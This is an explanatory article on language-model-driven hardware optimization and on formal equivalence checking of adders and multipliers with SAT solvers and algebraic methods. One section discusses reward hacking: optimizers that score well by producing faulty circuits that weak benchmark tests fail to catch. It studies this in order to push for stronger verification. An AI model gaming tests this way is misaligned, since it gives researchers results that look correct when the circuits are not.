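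The model often wrote the same function in a different style, merged flags into a single register, or replaced long chains of conditions with parallel logic. It also switched between Verilog's two kinds of assignment, which can easily change what a circuit does. A formal check lets the model try such risky edits freely.

With open-source synthesis, the best of three language models reduced the product of area and delay by 10.5% on average. When Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a commercial synthesis tool, the reduction was only 1.77%. The commercial tool often turned the original and new code into the same netlist, much as Google's tools independently made the same saving as AlphaEvolve. Delay fell by 10.6% in one of the 11 designs, an audio circuit, and did not change in the other ten.

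These results suggest some caution about gains measured only with open-source tools. RTLScout's percentages also come from such tools, although its 16-bit multipliers outperformed published designs that another researcher synthesized with commercial software.

### Training a model on a single design

*Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings, but its system, TTT-RTL, accepts designs based on simulation alone. TTT-RTL uses test-time training, in which the language model continues to learn while it works on a particular problem. Over 100 training steps for each design, a small open model called Qwen3-8B proposes versions, receives a reward for each and adjusts its weights. The system also stores good versions so that the model can build on them.

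A version that compiles and passes the tests receives

reward = 0.1 + 1 + 10 × (cost of the reference / cost of the new version).

The main benchmark measures a circuit by the product of its area, delay and power. A version with the same product as the reference earns a reward of 11.1, one with half the product earns 21.1, and the reward has no upper limit. A version that compiles but fails a test earns only 0.1, so the reward strongly favors passing the tests and then reducing the product as far as the tests allow.

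Zhou and colleagues tried TTT-RTL on a unit from the XuanTie C910, an open-source commercial processor. The unit predicts how many leading zeros the result of a floating-point operation will have. TTT-RTL reduced the product of the unit's area and delay by 59.4%. Without the training and the stored versions, the same language model produced no correct design in 3,200 attempts.

The researchers compared each version of this unit with the original on about 1,050 inputs and describe the result as functionally equivalent. That claim is too strong, because the unit takes two 24-bit numbers and a mode bit, which allows 2⁴⁹ input combinations. They could easily have done a complete check, because the model left the first half of the circuit unchanged and the second half depends on just 24 bits. Those bits have about 16.8 million combinations, fewer than the number of inputs that RTLScout tries on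 every candidate multiplier.

The published code looks correct. The original searches for the first 1 among 24 bits in one long chain. The new version divides the bits into six groups of four, finds the first group that contains a 1, and then finds the first 1 in that group. This is a sensible way to reduce delay, so the saving is plausible even though the tests don't prove equivalence.

The main results come from RTLLM 2.0, a benchmark of small design problems with reference circuits and tests. TTT-RTL produced accepted versions for 48 of 49 designs. On the 44 designs that all the compared systems completed, it reduced the optimization objective by 65.1% on average. REvolution, the best of the earlier systems, achieved a 26.1% reduction with a different language model. The reliability of these figures depends on the quality of the benchmark's tests.

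### Faulty circuits that score well

An optimizer can raise its score by leaving out part of the function, a form of reward hacking. For example, CircuitEvo kept a wrong two-gate circuit when Bai and colleagues switched off its repair step, in an experiment that had no test of correctness. A weak test can have a similar effect, since the optimizer can discard any part of the function the test doesn't check.

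*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) used mutation testing to measure how weak the RTLLM tests are. This method introduces small faults into a correct design and counts how many the tests detect. A typical fault inverts an output or makes a register keep its old value. Across 46 designs, the tests caught 440 of 775 faults, and for 33 of the designs they caught fewer than 95%. Larger designs, which have more places for faults, tended to have weaker tests. In Bhadra's own benchmark, 14 of the 60 tests also caught fewer than 95% of the faults.

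Some of TTT-RTL's largest savings are on designs with very weak tests. The following table combines Bhadra's measurements with the results of Zhou and colleagues for ten designs. A relative cost of 1 means no change from the reference:

| Design | Faults that the tests caught | Relative cost, TTT-RTL | Relative cost, best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit adder | 0 of 1 | 0.014 | 1.152 |
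| Edge detector | 0 of 10 | 0.086 | 0.904 |
| Square-wave generator | 0 of 6 | 0.108 | 0.954 |
| Serial-to-parallel converter | 31% | 0.782 | 1.000 |
| 64-bit pipelined adder | 52% | 0.094 | 0.423 |
| Parallel-to-serial converter | 54% | 0.726 | 0.771 |
| 8-bit pipelined multiplier | 57% | 0.149 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit Booth multiplier | 82% | 0.691 | 0.918 |
| Odd frequency divider | 88% | 0.425 | none succeeded |
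| 8-bit multiplier | 100% | 0.311 | 0.153 |

The five lowest costs all belong to designs whose tests caught fewer than 60% of the faults, but the two converters show that a weak test doesn't always lead to a large saving.

The 8-bit adder is the most suspicious case. Its test accepted an adder with an inverted sum. The reference adder has an area of 48.9 square micrometres and a delay of 340 picoseconds. An 8-bit adder needs eight full adders, which take about 34 square micrometres in this cell library, or 70% of the reference's area. If power also fell to 70%, the delay would have to drop to about 10 picoseconds to reach a relative cost of 0.014, but a single NAND cell has a delay of 21 picoseconds. A complete adder almost certainly can't be that fast, so either the circuit is not a complete adder or the measurement is wrong.

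A measurement error is quite possible. Zhou and colleagues mention that the timing tool reported zero delay for a few designs, which distorts the cost. Neither they nor Bhadra report an equivalence check of the optimized circuits, so this is not a confirmed case of reward hacking. The three designs whose tests caught nothing don't explain the whole result, because the average saving on the other 41 would still be about 60%.

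For a small divider, the benchmark's reference design is itself faulty. Bhadra ran the benchmark's test on it and it failed, for example by giving a wrong answer for 123 divided by 123, where the test correctly expected 1. TTT-RTL's version passed, at 1.1% of the reference's cost. If Zhou and colleagues used the same test and reference, TTT-RTL's circuit cannot be equivalent to the reference. An equivalence check would then have rejected it, which would have been unhelpful because the fault was in the reference.

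Better language models do not solve the problem of weak tests. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired their designs after each failed test. The agents passed 78% of the RTLLM problems after the first round and all of them after the third. The researchers call such benchmarks "controlled proxies" and do not consider hardware design solved. A perfect score is weak evidence that the circuits are correct, because the tests miss so many faults.

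Tests written by language models can be unreliable too. *NoTB* (2026) describes a way to select designs when no reference circuit exists. The researchers first had four models write designs for the same task and selected the designs when all four behaved alike in simulation. Between 43% and 84% of the selected designs were correct, depending on which model wrote the test. *NoTB* therefore replaces the simulation with equivalence checks between the designs. A proof of equivalence doesn't depend on the choice of test inputs, but the models could still misunderstand the task in the same way.

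Another approach is to ask the language model for a proof as well as a design. In *CktFormalizer* (2026), models write circuits in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof, and then try to prove that each circuit meets its specification. They completed 19 of 30 proofs (63%) with feedback after each step and 16 without it. The synthesis tool Yosys confirmed equivalence for 73% of the designs, so the models probably failed to find proofs for some correct designs.

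## Checking equivalence by trying every input and by SAT solving

The simplest way to prove that two circuits are equivalent is to run both on every possible input. At a billion evaluations per second, the 2³² input pairs of a 16-bit multiplier take about 4 seconds. The 2⁶⁴ pairs of a 32-bit multiplier take about 585 years, and a thousand machines would still need seven months.

Larger circuits take longer to evaluate, but simulators save time by packing 64 input patterns into one machine word, so a single instruction evaluates an AND gate for all of them. In *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that their simulator tries every input pattern of a 32-input circuit within 4 minutes, but needs about half a day for 40 inputs.

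### Random and directed tests

Beyond that size, simulation can only sample the inputs. If a circuit with 64 input bits is wrong for a single input, the chance that a million different random tests include it is 10⁶/2⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Random tests are much better at finding common errors. If a circuit is wrong for one input in 100,000, a million random tests will miss the error only about once in 20,000 attempts.

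Engineers therefore add directed tests, which use inputs likely to expose faults, such as zero, the largest number and powers of two. For example, adding 1 to a number whose bits are all 1 reveals the long-carry fault that random tests of an adder would almost never find. But directed tests catch only the kinds of fault that engineers anticipated, and a learned optimizer may well make unexpected changes.

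### From a circuit to clauses

A SAT solver can often determine whether two circuits are equivalent without trying every input. The checking tool first builds a miter, which feeds the same inputs to both circuits, compares each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, and combines the XOR outputs with OR. The miter outputs 1 if any pair differs.

The tool then translates the miter into clauses. A clause is a list of variables, some of them inverted, joined by OR, and the solver looks for values that make every clause true. The usual translation, the Tseitin encoding, gives each gate its own variable. Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026), in *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, give the clauses for an AND gate. With + for OR and g′ for NOT g, as before, the gate g = a AND b becomes

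(g′ + a), (g′ + b) and (g + a′ + b′).

The two short clauses rule out g = 1 when an input is 0, and the long one rules out g = 0 when both inputs are 1. Each gate adds a few clauses, so the size of the formula is roughly proportional to the size of the circuit.

As an example, take two circuits for the product abc. One computes (ab)c and the other a(bc):

```
Circuit 1                    Clauses
x = a AND b                  (x' + a)  (x' + b)  (x + a' + b')
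F = x AND c                  (F' + x)  (F' + c)  (F + x' + c')

Circuit 2
y = b AND c                  (y' + b)  (y' + c)  (y + b' + c')
G = a AND y                  (G' + a)  (G' + y)  (G + a' + y')

F and G differ               (F + G)   (F' + G')
```

The solver starts with a guess, say F = 1, and works out what follows:

1. The clauses (F′ + x) and (F′ + c) force x = 1 and c = 1. Then (x′ + a) and (x′ + b) force a = 1 and b = 1.
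2. Since b and c are both 1, y must be 1. Since a and y are both 1, G must be 1.
3. F and G are now both 1, which violates (F′ + G′). The guess was wrong, so the solver adds the new clause (F′), which means that F must be 0.
4. With F = 0, the clause (F + G) forces G = 1. This forces a = 1 and y = 1, then b = 1 and c = 1, and then x = 1.
5. Since x and c are both 1, the clause (F + x′ + c′) requires F = 1, but F is 0. No guess remains to be changed, so no values satisfy all 14 clauses.

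The two circuits are therefore equivalent, and the solver needed only one guess to prove it. Most modern solvers use this method, called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver derives a new clause from each contradiction, which rules out the same conflicting assignments in the rest of the search.

Suppose that a faulty optimizer deletes the last gate of circuit 2 and uses y directly as the output. The guess F = 1 fails as before. With F = 0, y must be 1, so b and c are both 1. Then x must be 0 because F is 0 and c is 1, and a must be 0 because x is 0 and b is 1. These values satisfy all the clauses, so the solver has found a counterexample. When a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, circuit 1 outputs 0 and the faulty circuit outputs 1. Simulating the two circuits once on this input confirms the difference.

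### Merging equal signals

A large miter becomes much easier to solve when the tool can find signals inside the two circuits that compute the same function. The fastest method is structural hashing, which takes almost no time. The tool keeps a table of all AND gates, indexed by their inputs and any inversions, and reuses an earlier gate whenever a new one has the same inputs and inversions. This misses equal signals that the circuits compute in different ways, such as (ab)c and a(bc).

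SAT sweeping finds these as well:

1. The tool simulates the miter on random inputs and records the outputs of each signal as a string of bits, called its signature. Signals with the same signature might be equal.
2. Starting near the inputs, it picks two such signals and asks a SAT solver whether they can ever differ.
3. If they cannot, the tool merges them, which makes all later questions smaller.
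4. If they can, it adds the solver's counterexample to the simulated inputs. This separates the two signals and often others too.
5. It continues until it reaches the outputs.

Signals with different signatures cannot be equal. *A Semi-Tensor Product based Circuit Simulation for SAT-sweeping* (2023) notes that comparing signatures rules out most unequal pairs before the solver runs.

The serial and parallel graphs for 4-bit addition show why sweeping works well on adders. Both graphs contain the nodes 1:0 and 2:0, built from the same parents, so structural hashing merges them immediately. Only the last carry has a different structure. If C is the carry out of position 1, the two circuits compute

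serial: g₃ + p₃(g₂ + p₂C),

parallel: (g₃ + p₃g₂) + p₃p₂C.

The solver can treat C as a single variable and ignore the gates that produce it. That leaves five variables, so a 32-row truth table would be enough to prove the two carries equal.

Every legal prefix graph computes the carry out of each position i at its node i:0, so two prefix adders have matching signals at every position, however an optimizer arranges the nodes in between. Synthesis can hide some of the matches, but the remaining problems are usually manageable. In 144 of 192 designs of 64-bit multipliers, Kaufmann and Saccomani's tool replaced the final-stage adder with a ripple-carry adder, and a SAT solver proved every replacement correct. The written proofs for carry-lookahead adders, which compute carries for whole blocks of bits at once, reached 159 megabytes.

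### Why multipliers are hard

Two correct multipliers can share very few internal signals. Their partial products and output bits are the same, but different compressor trees produce different bits in between, as the two trees for 7 × 7 did. Sweeping therefore finds little to merge between the partial products and the outputs, so the solver has to handle the whole tree and the final-stage adder at once.

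Multipliers also contain many XOR gates, whose output is unknown until every input is known. With an AND gate, a single 0 input makes the output 0, so a solver can often make progress after one guess. But in a long chain of XOR gates, *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains, a solver must typically fix almost all the inputs before it can deduce anything. Compressor trees are full of such chains because the sum output of each 3:2 compressor is an XOR of three bits.

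Chen and colleagues measured the effect on an industrial arithmetic circuit. They used simulation to find pairs of signals that seemed equal, then tried to prove 48 of these pairs both with a SAT solver and by exhaustive simulation. These are some of the results:

| Input bits | Gates | SAT solver | Exhaustive simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 353 | 1.75 s | under 0.01 s |
| 20 | 452 | 5.47 s | under 0.01 s |
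| 22 | 556 | 29.4 s | 0.02 s |
| 24 | 678 | 137 s | 0.08 s |
| 26 | 807 | 904 s | 0.65 s |
| 28 | 950 | over 1 hour | 2.94 s |
| 32 | 2,262 | over 1 hour | 132 s |
| 96 | 4,280 | under 0.01 s | over 1 hour |

In the first five rows, every two additional input bits made the solver three to seven times slower, although the circuits grew only slightly. The pair in the last row has far more inputs and gates, but the solver proved it equivalent almost instantly. Pairs like this had few XOR chains. The solver failed on 10 of the 48 pairs and simulation failed on 16, but at least one of the two methods succeeded on every pair.

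The researchers combined the two methods in a sweeping tool called HybridCEC, which chooses between them for each pair by estimating the density of XOR chains. It also skips a proof when it has already proved a pair with the same arrangement of gates. Given one hour per circuit, HybridCEC proved 45 of 50 industrial circuits, while ABC's sweeping command &cec proved 25. For one circuit with 1,319 gates, the time fell from 26 minutes to a third of a second. The five circuits that HybridCEC did not prove had between 14,000 and 25,000 gates.

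In the same paper, SAT solvers could not prove within 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers were equal in their middle output bit, while exhaustive simulation finished in 4 minutes. The middle bit is especially hard because it depends on all 32 input bits and on the carries from every column to its right. This makes the missing running times for RL-MUL 2.0 more of a concern, since Zuo and colleagues used ABC to compare 16-bit multipliers with unusual compressor trees against a reference multiplier. Sweeping may have found enough matching signals to make the comparison feasible, but their paper doesn't give the structure of the reference.

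### Choosing a reference with the same structure

Solvers can handle much larger multipliers when the reference circuit resembles the circuit being checked. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a library of 64 reference multipliers for each bit width, each proved correct in advance with an algebraic method. The system takes a multiplier whose structure has been obscured by synthesis and works out how the multiplier forms its partial products. A neural network then predicts the type of compressor tree and final-stage adder, and a SAT-based checker compares the multiplier with the matching reference. A wrong prediction can slow the check but cannot make the system accept a wrong circuit, because every reference is a correct multiplier.

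With references of the right type, &cec verified all 64 optimized 64-bit multipliers in each of two test sets, averaging 8.5 seconds in one set and 6.8 in the other. The general SAT solver Kissat also verified them all, averaging 97 and 187 seconds respectively.

The researchers then compared one of these multipliers with references that did not match it. The multiplier had a Brent-Kung adder as its final stage:

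| Reference | Time |
|---|---|
| Same structure | 3.0 s |
| Ripple-carry adder instead | 3.4 s |
| Ladner-Fischer adder instead | 33 s |
| Kogge-Stone adder instead | 232 s |
| Carry-lookahead adder instead | 5,083 s |

In a related test, they kept the adder the same but used three references with different compressor trees. None of these checks finished.

A learned compressor tree, such as one from RL-MUL, may match nothing in the library because it differs from the classic designs, which is also what makes it useful. An engineer could instead use the pre-synthesis version of the tree as the reference. The SAT solver would then only have to confirm that synthesis preserved the function, but the engineer would need another way to prove that the tree itself multiplies correctly.

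### What theory says about the difficulty

Equivalence checking is coNP-complete. A counterexample is always a short proof that two circuits differ, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short when they are equivalent. The problem is also at least as hard as showing that a Boolean formula has no solution, because any formula can be written as a circuit, and the formula has no solution exactly when that circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0. A fast method for every pair of circuits would therefore also solve SAT quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

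This concerns the worst case, and particular families of circuits, such as adders, can be easy. To find out whether multipliers are too, researchers study the proofs that solvers produce. A CDCL solver's reasoning amounts to a resolution proof. Resolution has a single rule, which derives (A + B) from the clauses (A + x) and (B + x′). In the example above, (F′ + x) and (x′ + a) give (F′ + a). A proof that no solution exists ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. The solver needs at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof, so if every proof is enormous, the solver will be slow however well it guesses.

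In 2016 Armin Biere, who develops SAT solvers, submitted a set of multiplication problems to the SAT competition. He wrote that no known technique could prove xy = yx from the clauses for numbers wider than 16 bits, or x(y + z) = xy + xz for numbers wider than 12 bits. He conjectured that even xy = yx requires resolution proofs that grow exponentially with the number of bits.

Beame and Liew (2018) disproved this in *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* by constructing polynomial-size proofs for array multipliers, which add the partial products row by row, and for multipliers with Booth encoding. Their proofs for Wallace trees were slightly larger than polynomial. For each output bit at which the two sides might first differ, the proof derives a contradiction from a narrow strip of neighbouring columns, so it never has to deal with the whole multiplier.

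Their proofs cover identities in which each term multiplies at most two numbers, such as the two Biere tested. Checking the second, the distributive law, can replace comparison with the reference circuit. Suppose a circuit M satisfies M(x, y + z) = M(x, y) + M(x, z) and M(x, 1) = x. Then M(x, 2) = M(x, 1) + M(x, 1) = 2x, M(x, 3) = 3x, and so on, so M is a correct multiplier.

It seemed for several years that short proofs existed and solvers merely failed to find them. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, gives a less hopeful picture. The best known proofs of xy = yx grow as n⁶ log n for n-bit numbers. For 64 bits this is about 4 × 10¹¹, even before any constant factor, so the proofs are "short" only in theory. Solvers do not find them even with substantial guidance. Liew also proved that for (xy)z = x(yz), short resolution proofs don't exist at all. Their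 size must be at least

2 to the power of c(n/log n)^(1/4), for some constant c,

which eventually grows faster than any polynomial. The result holds for array multipliers and Wallace trees but not for Booth multipliers. It also gives no useful minimum at practical sizes. With c = 1 and n = 64, the formula requires fewer than four steps. And because it concerns products of three numbers, it does not show that comparing two ordinary multipliers must take exponential time.

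Even when a short proof exists, a solver may not find it. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) explain in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that finding a short resolution proof is NP-hard in general. They studied proofs that work through a miter piece by piece and carry forward only a summary of what has been proved so far. For xy = yx, one way of dividing the miter gives a polynomial-size proof. But if the division separates a whole multiplier from the rest, the summary has to describe multiplication itself, which takes at least 2ⁿ clauses for n-bit numbers, or more than 4 billion when n is 32.

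Singh and colleagues also found that short proofs of a + b = b + a exist for a simplified floating-point adder. This is encouraging for RTLScout's 32-bit floating-point adder, which was tested only on sampled inputs. But the miter for a + b = b + a compares two copies of the same circuit, one with its inputs swapped, which is easier than comparing an original with a restructured version.

### How far current solvers get

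General improvements in SAT solving have done little for multipliers. Liew cites a 2025 test on multiplier comparisons in which the modern solver Kissat did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat. *FORWORD* (2025) applies sweeping to multi-bit numbers instead of single bits, and its multiplier test compares two 10-bit multipliers with different structures. A simulator could try all their input pairs, about a million, in a fraction of a second.

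In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write new SAT solvers for 189 families of problems, at an average cost of $37 each. A separate program checked every answer, so the researchers did not have to trust the solvers. Including checking time, the new solvers were on average five times as fast as the best of four recent competition winners for each family. They also outperformed existing tools on equivalence problems from two open-source chip projects.

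Changing the way a tool presents the problem to the solver can also help. Zhu and colleagues group the gates of both circuits into small blocks with two to four inputs, and choose the blocks so that those in one circuit line up with those in the other. They also look for XOR gates and treat them as equations. Writing ⊕ for XOR, suppose that

u ⊕ v ⊕ w = 0 and v ⊕ w ⊕ t = 1.

Combining the two equations cancels v and w and leaves u ⊕ t = 1, so t is always the inverse of u. A solver that works only with clauses would have to try several combinations of values to discover this.

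Zhu and colleagues tested the method on more than 1,700 comparisons, with a limit of one hour each. Kissat's average time fell from 494 to 42 seconds, counting each failure as two hours. ABC's cec command, which already uses sweeping, solved 1,735 problems with or without the new method, but its average time fell from 277 to 93 seconds. The full method solved all 20 comparisons of 32-bit multipliers within 2,000 seconds. Without the XOR equations, only 7 finished in that time and 19 within the hour. The researchers compared each circuit with a synthesized version of itself, so the two multipliers in a pair probably had similar compressor trees.

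### When the check gives no answer

A SAT-based check can prove that two circuits are equivalent, find an input on which they differ, or time out. An optimizer needs a rule for handling circuits whose check times out.

If the system rejects circuits whose checks time out, every accepted circuit is still proven correct, but some of the rejected ones may have been good designs. Checks are most likely to time out on circuits that share few internal signals with the reference, so the search will tend to favour designs that resemble existing ones.

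If the system falls back on testing a sample of inputs, as RTLScout did for two 32-bit multipliers, it can keep unusual designs but no longer guarantees that they are correct. As with weak benchmark tests, a faulty circuit that passes may well get the best score.

A timeout is not a reliable sign that a circuit is correct, even though solvers often find errors quickly. In the *ReVEAL* experiments, Chen and colleagues created faulty 64-bit multipliers by rewiring three gates in each. The checker found a counterexample in 0.05 seconds on average and always within 2 seconds. However, they kept only circuits whose faults random simulation could detect, so these times give little evidence of how quickly a checker would find the rare faults that sampling would miss.

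Designers can often make a proof easier before giving up on it. ReVEAL runs three solvers at the same time and stops when one has an answer. A tool can also split the check by fixing some of the input bits. Fixing 6 bits to each combination of values, for example, gives 64 smaller checks that can run in parallel, and the circuits are equivalent if all 64 proofs succeed.

When an optimizer makes one small edit at a time, it may help to compare each version with the previous one instead of with the original reference. If every version is equivalent to its predecessor, the last is equivalent to the first, and neighbouring versions usually share most of their signals. This works well for local changes to general logic but may help less with compressor trees, where moving one compressor can change many of the signals after it. For multipliers, engineers have had more success with algebraic methods,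 which describe groups of bits as numbers and can therefore use the fact that a compressor preserves their sum.

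## Proving multipliers correct with algebra

Algebraic tools write both the circuit and its intended function as polynomials, then check that the two cancel. They are weakest on the final-stage adder and on circuits that synthesis has rearranged.

### From gates to polynomials

Here + again means ordinary addition, not OR. Each gate becomes a polynomial in its inputs, which are always 0 or 1:

| Gate | Polynomial |
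|---|---|
| NOT x | 1 − x |
| x AND y | xy |
| x OR y | x + y − xy |
| x XOR y | x + y − 2xy |

Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the tools also replace x² with x wherever it appears.

The wanted function becomes a polynomial too. Let A and B be the two input numbers and S the output number, each written as a sum of bits times powers of two. The specification polynomial is

S − A·B,

and the circuit is a correct multiplier exactly when this equals 0 for every input. The polynomial takes the place of a reference circuit, and it is short enough for anyone to read.

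To check a circuit, the tool starts with the specification polynomial and replaces each output bit with the polynomial of the gate that produces it. It then replaces that gate's inputs in the same way, and continues until only the circuit's inputs remain. If all the terms cancel, the circuit is correct. Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen (2026) point out in *Avoiding Big Integers* that this kind of question can take doubly exponential time for arbitrary systems of polynomial equations. Circuits avoid this worst case because each gate's output stands alone on one side of its equation, so substitution is enough.

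### A 2-bit multiplier, step by step

A multiplier for two 2-bit numbers needs four AND gates for the partial products and two half adders:

```
Partial products       First half adder      Second half adder
m0 = a0 AND b0         s1 = m1 XOR m2        s2 = m3 XOR c
m1 = a1 AND b0         c  = m1 AND m2        s3 = m3 AND c
m2 = a0 AND b1
m3 = a1 AND b1         s0 = m0
```

Its specification polynomial is

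8s₃ + 4s₂ + 2s₁ + s₀ − 4a₁b₁ − 2a₁b₀ − 2a₀b₁ − a₀b₀.

The reduction takes three steps:

1. Replace s₃ with m₃c and s₂ with m₃ + c − 2m₃c. Then 8s₃ + 4s₂ becomes 8m₃c + 4m₃ + 4c − 8m₃c, which is 4m₃ + 4c.
2. Replace c with m₁m₂ and s₁ with m₁ + m₂ − 2m₁m₂. Then 4c + 2s₁ becomes 4m₁m₂ + 2m₁ + 2m₂ − 4m₁m₂, which is 2m₁ + 2m₂.
3. The outputs have now become 4m₃ + 2m₁ + 2m₂ + m₀. Replacing each m with its two input bits gives 4a₁b₁ + 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁ + a₀b₀, which cancels the rest of the polynomial and leaves 0.

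The products in the first two steps cancel because the tool replaces the sum and carry of a half adder together. The reduction therefore follows the invariant for compressor trees backwards, from the outputs to the partial products.

If a faulty optimizer replaces the XOR gate for s₂ with an OR gate, step 1 leaves an extra term, 4m₃c. In terms of the inputs, this is 4·a₁b₁·a₁b₀·a₀b₁, which simplifies to 4a₀a₁b₀b₁ because a squared bit equals itself. Kaufmann and Biere (2023), in *Improving AMULET2 for verifying multiplier circuits using SAT solving and computer algebra*, explain how to turn such a remainder into a counterexample. They choose a remaining term with the fewest variables, set those variables to 1 and set all other inputs to 0. Every other term contains a variable set to 0, so only the chosen term is nonzero. Here all four inputs are set to 1, and the faulty circuit computes 3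 × 3 as 13, which is 4 too large.

Real tools usually read AIGs, where an XOR takes several AND gates, so the cancellation comes later. *Extracting Linear Relations from Gröbner Bases for Formal Verification of And-Inverter Graphs* (Kaufmann and Berthomieu, 2024) works through the first four substitutions for the AIG of a 2-bit multiplier. The polynomial grew from 8 terms to 13, and its longest product grew from two variables to three. For 16-bit multipliers, the paper cites intermediate polynomials with more than a million terms.

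### Why prefix adders make the polynomials explode

The final-stage adder largely determines how bad this growth becomes, and the two 4-bit prefix graphs from the section on adders show why. Let x₃ and y₃ be the bits added in position 3, with g₃ = x₃y₃ and p₃ = x₃ XOR y₃ as before. The outputs of this position contribute 2c₃ + s₃, where s₃ = p₃ + c₂ − 2p₃c₂.

In the serial graph, c₃ is g₃ OR p₃c₂. Since g₃ and p₃ are never both 1, this OR is the same as the sum g₃ + p₃c₂. Then

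2c₃ + s₃ = 2g₃ + 2p₃c₂ + p₃ + c₂ − 2p₃c₂ = 2g₃ + p₃ + c₂ = x₃ + y₃ + c₂.

No products remain, and the tool can move on to position 2 with a single carry.

In the parallel graph, c₃ = G + Pc₁, where G and P are the generate and propagate bits of node 3:2. Now

2c₃ + s₃ = 2G + 2Pc₁ + p₃ + c₂ − 2p₃c₂,

and nothing cancels. The tool has to replace G with g₃ + p₃g₂, P with p₃p₂ and the c₂ in the last product with g₂ + p₂c₁ before it reaches the same result. In the final-stage adder of a 64-bit multiplier, some nodes cover dozens of positions. The tool must then carry a large number of products at once, and each substitution can multiply their number.

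Long chains of OR gates, which adders of this kind use to compute carries early, make matters worse. Kaufmann and Biere give the formula for n signals:

x₁ OR x₂ OR … OR xₙ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ).

This expression expands to 2ⁿ − 1 terms for n signals, which is 7 terms for three signals and more than a billion for thirty. A tool that doesn't use facts such as g₃p₃ = 0 also keeps terms that are always zero.

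This is a particular problem for learned designs, because the adder searches described earlier all produce prefix adders, and so does AC-Refiner when it designs the final stage of a multiplier.

### AMulet2 replaces the adder

SAT solvers compare adders easily but have trouble with compressor trees, while algebra has the opposite strengths. AMulet2, the tool that Kaufmann and Biere describe, gives each method the part it is good at:

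1. It looks for a final-stage adder that computes its carries separately from its sums.
2. It replaces this adder with a ripple-carry adder that has the same inputs.
3. A SAT solver proves the two adders equivalent.
4. AMulet2 reduces the specification polynomial for the simplified multiplier to zero.

To find the adder, AMulet2 searches for the equations s = p XOR c and p = x XOR y. These hold in every prefix adder, regardless of the order in which it combines the carries, so AMulet2 should be able to find the adder even in an unusual graph from a learned search, as long as these gates are still recognizable.

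AMulet2 keeps the polynomials small in two further ways. It first eliminates many internal signals by substituting their definitions into the polynomials of the gates they feed. It also drops any term whose coefficient is a multiple of 2²ⁿ. This is safe because S and A·B both lie between 0 and 2²ⁿ − 1, so if they are equal modulo 2²ⁿ, they are equal.

The method is very fast when it works. In *Guess and Prove*, Hofstadler and Kaufmann (2025) tested AMulet2, which verified a 64-bit multiplier with Booth encoding and a Kogge-Stone adder in 0.6 seconds.

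### TalisMan2 guesses linear relations

The explosion comes from products of signals, and Hofstadler and Kaufmann designed their tool TalisMan to avoid them. It gives every partial product aₖbₗ a variable of its own, tₖₗ, which turns the specification polynomial into

Σⱼ 2ʲsⱼ − Σₖ Σₗ 2ᵏ⁺ˡtₖₗ.

This polynomial is linear, meaning no term multiplies two variables. If the tool substitutes only linear relations, such as 2·carry + sum = x + y + z for a full adder, the polynomial stays linear and cannot have many more terms than the circuit has signals.

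The difficulty is finding enough linear relations. TalisMan2, the improved version by Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen, first looks for half and full adders by comparing the truth tables of small pieces with up to three inputs. This works even if the gates inside an adder have an unfamiliar arrangement. For other parts of the circuit, it guesses relations from examples:

1. It selects a piece of the circuit and samples values that its signals can take together.
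2. It uses linear algebra to find all linear relations that hold in every sample.
3. A SAT solver tries to prove each relation for all inputs of the piece.
4. If the solver finds a counterexample, the tool adds it to the samples and guesses again.
5. If no relation contains the signal that the tool wants to replace, it tries a larger piece.

A half adder shows how a wrong guess is corrected. Suppose the tool has sampled only these three cases:

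| x | y | sum | carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The relations carry = 0 and sum = x + y both fit the cases so far, but the SAT solver refutes them with x = y = 1, where the sum is 0 and the carry is 1. Once the tool adds this case, the only relation left, apart from multiples of it, is x + y = 2·carry + sum. Wrong guesses slow the tool down but can't make it accept a faulty multiplier, because it uses only relations that the solver has proved.

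For a prefix adder, TalisMan2 treats the whole adder as one piece, because the relations depend on all its carries together. Random inputs make poor samples. For example, the AND of 20 signals is 1 for only about one random input in a million, so the tool would wrongly infer that it is always 0. TalisMan2 therefore uses a sampler designed to vary the values of all the signals, not just the inputs. With plain random inputs, it failed on 24 of 207 test multipliers.

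Large coefficients are another obstacle, since those for a 64-bit multiplier reach 2¹²⁷. TalisMan2 avoids them by calculating with remainders modulo eight different primes of about 16 bits each. The absolute value of the specification polynomial is always less than 2¹²⁸, so if it is divisible by every prime and the product of the primes is at least 2¹²⁸, it must be 0. The smaller numbers also make the problem easier for the SAT solver. With 31-bit primes, the tool solved only 161 of the 207 tests.

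When the search for linear relations gets stuck, TalisMan2 returns to ordinary substitution. Of the 207 tests, linear relations alone solved 98 and ordinary substitution alone solved 79, but the combination solved all of them within the limit of five minutes each.

### What is now within reach at 64 bits

Of these tests, 192 form a standard collection of 64-bit multipliers, which combines two ways of generating partial products, eight ways of adding them and twelve final-stage adders. Each circuit has between 38,000 and 52,000 gates. Kaufmann and Saccomani also verified all 192 with AMulet2 and TalisMan2.

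TalisMan2 took from about 2 seconds to about 2 minutes per design, depending mostly on the final-stage adder. These are the times that Hofstadler and colleagues report for multipliers with Booth encoding and a Wallace tree:

| Final-stage adder | Time |
|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 4.8 s |
| Brent-Kung | 5.2 s |
| Ladner-Fischer | 6.6 s |
| Kogge-Stone | 11.9 s |
| Carry-lookahead | 81.5 s |

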